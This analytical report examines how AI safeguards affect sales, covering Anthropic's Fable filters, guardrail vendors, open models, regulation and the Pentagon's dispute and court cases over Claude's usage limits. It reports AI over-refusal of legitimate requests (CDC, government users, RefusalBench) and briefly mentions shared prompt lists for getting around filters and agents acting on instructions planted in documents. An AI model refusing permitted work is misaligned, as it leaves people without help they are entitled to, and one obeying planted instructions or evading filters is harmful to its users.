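Misuse filters probably explain less of Fable's slow start than its price or retention rule. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at the launch that the filters would send a request to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The higher price and the retention rule applied to every session. Filters could still have been the deciding factor for a biotech or security company, because they would interrupt far more than 5% of its sessions.

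### Paying for more guardrails

Some companies add their own restrictions with guardrail products. This software sits between a company's staff and an AI model and checks requests and answers against the company's rules. It might remove clients' names from a request before it leaves the company, or stop an AI agent from acting on instructions it found in a document.

Forrester tells its clients that they need such products even if they use Fable. Anthropic designs and adjusts its filters to prevent the harms it is concerned about, and customers don't control how sensitive the filters are. A filter for bioweapons, for example, won't stop an employee from pasting next quarter's results into a chatbot. Forrester also advises companies to make their software suppliers disclose which models they use and what guardrails those models have, since any supplier could start using Fable without telling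 its customers.

That recommendation comes from an advisory firm and doesn't show how many companies have followed it. Acquisitions are a slightly better sign that somebody expects to make money from guardrails. In September 2025 the network company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which makes guardrail software, and the security company Check Point announced that it would buy a similar firm, Lakera. These deals reflect expected sales, so a figure for what customers spend on guardrails, separate from the larger security packages that often include them, would be much more useful.

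The same company can want guardrails and also want fewer of the vendor's restrictions. Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams would share about Fable would be a list of prompts for getting around its filters. Their colleagues in compliance might be buying extra filters at the same time. Abliteration AI is selling to both groups by combining unrestricted models with a tool for enforcing the customer's own policy.

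### Cheaper models

Companies could also buy models with weaker safeguards because those models are cheaper. Ramp's best measure of this is payments to model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including many open-weight and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of companies that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share rose to 6.1% in July.

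Of the companies using the platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were not leaving the leading developers. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for all companies that bought AI. The cheaper models seem to be extra tools for companies that already use a lot of AI.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that open models account for 19% of companies' AI use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If the two percentages cover the same market, the price formula above implies that companies pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open models as for closed ones. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present open models as a minor threat. Its spending figures may also omit some of what companies pay for the computers that run open models.

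The growth in open models is weak evidence of demand for fewer safeguards, because a cheap model isn't necessarily a permissive one. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, refused more of the benign requests in *RefusalBench* than any Claude model did. A company that chose it to save money could end up with more refusals. A company that runs an open model can avoid the vendor's filters and data retention, but spending data can't show how many buyers chose one for that reason.

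Companies achieve much of the saving by using the leading developers' cheaper models. Some have made cheaper models the default for all staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the models driving the growth in volume include Anthropic's Sonnet series and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The average price that companies paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68. A customer who moves from Fable to Sonnet pays Anthropic less but is still subject to its usage policy.

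### Anthropic's growth and the case for safety as a selling point

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company grew twelvefold with some of the strictest safeguards in the industry. This rules out the strongest worry about safeguards, that customers will desert any company that keeps them, but it is much harder to tell whether the safeguards helped.

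Part of the growth came from the market. Menlo estimates that companies' spending on using AI grew by a factor of 5.4 in about the same period, from $33 billion to $177 billion. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as the market, its quarterly revenue would have reached about $7.5 billion. The other $9.5 billion would then have come from gaining on its competitors. Menlo also estimates that Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose from 40% to 55%, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

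Ramp's payment records show a much narrower lead, because they count customers and not dollars.

| Month in 2026 | Companies paying Anthropic | Companies paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), those for May from Kitson, and the rest from Ramp. Both companies rose by about seven points between April and May, which looks more like the result of a change in Ramp's method or sample than of one month's sales. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), the index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any that paid any amount for AI during the month, so a company that subscribes for one employee counts the same as one that spends millions.

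Benaich, who is also an AI investor, contrasts this with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI. Ramp's figure for September was 55.9%. People can use AI at work without their company paying for it, and McKinsey's respondents more often worked for large organisations. Neither figure shows why a company chose its vendor. Ramp also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for controlling AI spending and often warns in its letters that this spending is getting out of hand.

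Coding is the obvious alternative explanation for Anthropic's success. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimates that revenue from the leading developers' own coding agents, such as Claude Code, rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Fable 5.1 did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0. An engineering manager therefore had a good reason to buy Claude even without considering its safeguards against bioweapons.

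Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses in Ramp's sample provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from it. Most of these are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. They rarely ask about pathogens, so most will seldom trigger the safeguards that biologists complain about. Anthropic could make its biology filters very strict, or remove them, with almost no effect on this revenue.

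Comparing vendors shows no consistent reward for strict or lenient safeguards. Google lost share in Menlo's figures, although Gemini refused far fewer benign biology requests than Claude. SpaceX's AI business, which sells Grok, grew fastest in Ramp's October data, rising 2.2 points in a month to 6.3% of companies. Kharazian credits a strong coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. Grok's growth despite its safety reputation suggests that a clean safety record isn't decisive for companies, though it still has only about one-seventh as many customers as Anthropic.

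Safety and ability are also hard to separate in a coding agent. An agent that follows instructions carefully and doesn't delete files without permission is both safer and more useful. Customers who buy such an agent are paying for a kind of safety, though one that mainly protects them.

Anthropic's warnings about its own models may also work as advertising. In April it described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, and two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who regard such statements as scare-mongering for marketing. A company that hears a model is dangerously good at hacking also learns that it is very good at understanding software. The warnings would then advertise the model's ability, even to buyers who disliked every safeguard.

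### What the filing tells investors

Anthropic's filing to go public presents safety as part of the company's identity. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. That structure requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives investors notice that Anthropic might give up some profit.

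The filing also lists ways the company's usage limits could reduce sales. According to Nolan, the dispute with the Pentagon over those limits could damage the company's reputation however the court cases end, and customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some of those customers may not object to the limits themselves. A defence supplier, for example, could like Claude's rules but avoid Claude for fear of losing government work.

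*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's filing also discusses the data retention problem with Fable. Mowshowitz lists that problem among the reasons quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. The others are users' dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possibly the season. Nobody outside the company can say how much each cause contributed, and 47% would still be high quarterly growth for most businesses.

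Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list many things that will probably never happen. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing describe risks. Including a risk shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it worth disclosing, but not that it has cost the company much. The filing may also understate how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it does, to make the company sound more like an ordinary business.

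### Laws that shape what companies buy

Regulation can make a company want safeguards that it would not otherwise pay for. Under the EU AI Act, businesses that use AI for certain high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for loans, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants therefore needs audit records, and it may prefer to hold them itself, as Anthropic's new system allows.

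These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for most such uses. Companies signing contracts now still have some reason to prepare, since they may be using the same systems when the duties begin.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so protection against catastrophic misuse doesn't depend on whether buyers will pay to protect outsiders. This duty began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break it. A company selling in Europe therefore can't win customers by dropping safeguards against catastrophic misuse altogether, although developers still have some room to decide how strict to be.

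American federal purchasing rules have different aims. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, a requirement similar to what a bank would ask for. In December 2025 it told agencies to add contract terms requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a contract clause that would have barred a vendor's model from refusing work because of the vendor's own discretionary policies and let agencies use the model for any lawful purpose. The agency wanted control over the rules, and it was a large enough buyer to write that demand into a standard contract. A vendor that accepted such terms would have to maintain a less restricted version of its model for the government or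 loosen the version it sells to everyone. Anthropic had already lost much of its federal business because President Trump ordered all agencies in February to stop using its technology.

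## The Pentagon's demand for Claude without usage limits

Trump's order followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two usage limits. Anthropic sued, so emails, memos and contract terms from the negotiations are now in court records. The Pentagon relied on Claude but chose to replace it rather than accept limits on its use. As part of the government, the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic, which makes it harder to tell how much the limits themselves hurt the company.

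### Two limits in a permissive contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the relationship in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

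Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. It had no filter that could block an answer, only a monitor that recorded risk scores Anthropic couldn't see. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

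These two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military was doing with the model.

The government had also run into ordinary over-refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon's complaint was harder to resolve because Anthropic had deliberately forbidden the uses in question.

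### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

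The same month, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that used Claude through the defence software company Palantir. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access to Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

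On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

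Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order to federal agencies, giving some, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day.

Even so, negotiations with Anthropic continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

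It isn't clear how much of the $200 million Anthropic lost, or when. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin replied that her temporary order in March had restored the earlier arrangements.

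### Who should decide what is allowed

The Pentagon's practical argument was that a restriction might interfere with an operation. Michael, who led the negotiations, said he had worried that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next raid and put troops at risk. The military had no other supplier ready. Michael also objected to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions, because he understood it to mean officials would have to call the company for permission in real time. Even a cooperative supplier might answer too slowly in a war.

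The Pentagon's other argument was about accountability. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not the management of an AI company.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He wrote that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

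Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was about what the law should allow. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. "All lawful uses" would therefore include something Anthropic considered incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's argument about accountability is stronger here, because Anthropic was making a political judgment as well as a technical one.

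The argument about interrupted operations is weaker. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing mainly that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Any AI company could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

Refusals by the model were a concern, though. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But deleting two contract terms wouldn't have changed how Anthropic had trained the model. To reduce the risk of refusals, the Pentagon needed better testing and a second supplier.

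### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said it had kept limits of its own. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract and an amendment of 2 March.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's first agreement | OpenAI's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
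| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus cloud-only access, OpenAI's filters and its security-cleared staff | No change announced |

The first agreement added little to existing law. Its weapons clause applied only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the Pentagon's weapons directive by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control mentions policy without a date.

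The amendment went further on surveillance. It covers personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's example of a gap in the law. It also excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement. But it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Anthropic had worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the wording might not cover that.

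Within days of punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed in writing to a surveillance limit fairly close to one of the two it had rejected. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's version easier to accept because that version was tied more closely to the law. It may also have been more willing to compromise with a company that hadn't criticised it in public.

OpenAI also kept more practical control over its model than Anthropic had. It runs the model on cloud servers with its own filters, which it can update, and says it hasn't given the Pentagon a version without guardrails. Those filters could interrupt an operation more easily than a clause in Anthropic's contract could. The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms suggests that it didn't mainly want fewer refusals.

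The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who decides which lawful uses are acceptable. But the evidence is OpenAI's own description of a deal it was defending against heavy criticism, so the full contract could give a different impression.

OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told it that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk.

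### The consumer reaction

Many consumers disliked OpenAI's deal. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on Saturday 28 February. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's American App Store. The figures are estimates from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm.

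| Change from the day before, United States | Friday 27 Feb | Saturday 28 Feb | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads on Saturday were about 2.07 times Thursday's, after increases of 37% and 51% (1.37 × 1.51). By Sunday, Claude had about 27% more daily users than on Thursday.

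A percentage change from one day to the next doesn't show how many people were involved. Suppose 0.1% of ChatGPT's users delete the app on a normal day (an invented figure). A 295% increase raises that to 0.395%, so an extra 0.295% of users leave. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. If the two apps had 60 million and 1 million users, the extra uninstalls would come to 177,000. That would be a small loss for ChatGPT, but if all those people moved to Claude, its audience would grow by 18%.

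Daily comparisons also mix the reaction to the news with people's weekly habits. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by about 17% over the weekend, but Lee puts it only 2% below the previous week. Much of the drop probably happens every weekend, when people aren't using ChatGPT for work or school.

Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Someone can delete ChatGPT in protest, keep using the website and reinstall the app later. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions is better evidence of commitment, and it rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday. But it grew from a much smaller base than ChatGPT's, and Lee gives no dollar figures.

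Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time on 2 March, but it still had far fewer users. The App Store ranking exaggerates the shift because most people who want ChatGPT already have it.

The dispute wasn't the only reason for Claude's rise. The app ranked 124th on 28 January and had apparently climbed into the twenties by 22 February, before Hegseth gave his ultimatum. News reports about the negotiations may have helped, but something else probably attracted users too. Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier. Gemini's downloads also grew faster than usual that weekend, although Google had no part in the dispute.

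Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when people had been uninstalling ChatGPT at about three times the normal rate for four days. The figures can't show whether the new Claude users stayed. Even after the protest, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for far more people than Claude in Zou's June survey. Without a similar survey from February, we can't tell how much of Claude's share came from the protest.

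Anthropic's two limits also had little effect on what these consumers could do themselves, since few people need a chatbot to control a weapon or monitor a country. Some may have wanted protection from government surveillance, and others may have been protesting against Trump, the military or OpenAI. Their reaction suggests that limits on other people's use can attract customers, but it is little evidence of whether those customers would put up with more refusals of their own requests.

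### What the Pentagon gave up

Replacing Claude was a lot of work. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets, had prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Every replacement needed security approval before it could run on classified systems, and an expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

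Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude, which it had called a security risk. McNamee, citing sources who spoke to the Washington Post, reported that Claude, used through Maven, remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran.

In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had slightly missed its deadline, but half a year is still quick for a change of this size.

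Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had pushed for the change, so he had an incentive to call it a success. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is not a fair test of the new models.

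If Michael is right about the new models, the Pentagon gave up little quality to escape Anthropic's limits. It still paid for the transition and took on the risk of changing software during a war, which suggests a strong preference for fewer limits. But the Pentagon had reason to pay for alternatives even if Anthropic had accepted its terms, since Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

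### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, but under the second law, only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation. The two cases therefore went to different courts, and they had different results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
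|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Result | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

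Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's "arrogance" and politics when they announced the measures, and that the Pentagon wrote its risk assessment afterwards. The government's other actions were also inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. It had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, continued negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

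She also found that the Pentagon had broken the procedures in section 3252 and that Anthropic had not had a proper chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

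The D.C. Circuit considered a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

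The majority was also more willing to defer to the Pentagon on military risk. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation.

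Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that, under the majority's reasoning, the next AI supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are compatible in how they read the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for unrelated work. The courts differ more on why the government acted. Lin found that public criticism was a substantial reason, and the D.C. Circuit did not find this.

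On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the decision would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

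The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the limits cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated that this would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers had contacted the company with worries about the measures.

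That estimate was a forecast, and Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win a court order. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump announced them, although the second designation stayed in force. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions, but the court record contains no count of actual losses on that scale. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

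Anthropic was more reassuring outside court. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The two statements may be consistent, because Amodei was describing the formal letter, which covered work on Pentagon contracts, while the court forecast assumed that Hegseth could also enforce his much wider boycott.

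Most of the forecast loss therefore came from the punishment rather than the limits alone. A private company that rejected the same terms would simply have bought another model.

| Lost business | Immediate cause | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | The Pentagon wouldn't buy with the limits | The Pentagon may buy elsewhere |
| Contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon systems | Supply chain designation | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
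| Contractors' unrelated use | Hegseth's boycott | Lin blocked it |
| Other federal agencies | Trump's order | Lin blocked it |

The direct cost of the limits was small for a company of Anthropic's size. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic probably also lost later military contracts because of the limits, and those could have been worth much more.

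About 417,000 new consumer subscriptions at $20 a month would replace $100 million a year in revenue. Claude's sudden popularity could have brought in that many, but nobody has published the number. Some of those subscribers might have joined because the government's attack made the dispute famous, so the punishment may have brought Anthropic new customers as well as driving some away.

The division in the table is approximate. Anthropic could have lost some civilian sales over the limits even without a ban, since the General Services Administration drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies in March. But one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The government's measures almost certainly caused that loss.

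The D.C. Circuit's decision makes punishment part of what a supplier has to consider before refusing the Pentagon's terms:

expected cost of keeping the limits = lost sales to the Pentagon + chance of designation × losses from designation

Suppose a supplier would lose $100 million a year in Pentagon sales by keeping its usage limits, and a designation would cost it another $2 billion (both figures are invented). With no chance of designation, keeping the limits costs $100 million. A 10% chance raises the expected cost to $300 million, even though the Pentagon's demand for a product without limits hasn't changed. The supplier might then reasonably give in, especially if it is smaller than Anthropic. Ordinary customers can't impose this second cost, so the Pentagon case is a poor guide to what most companies would lose by keeping their limits.
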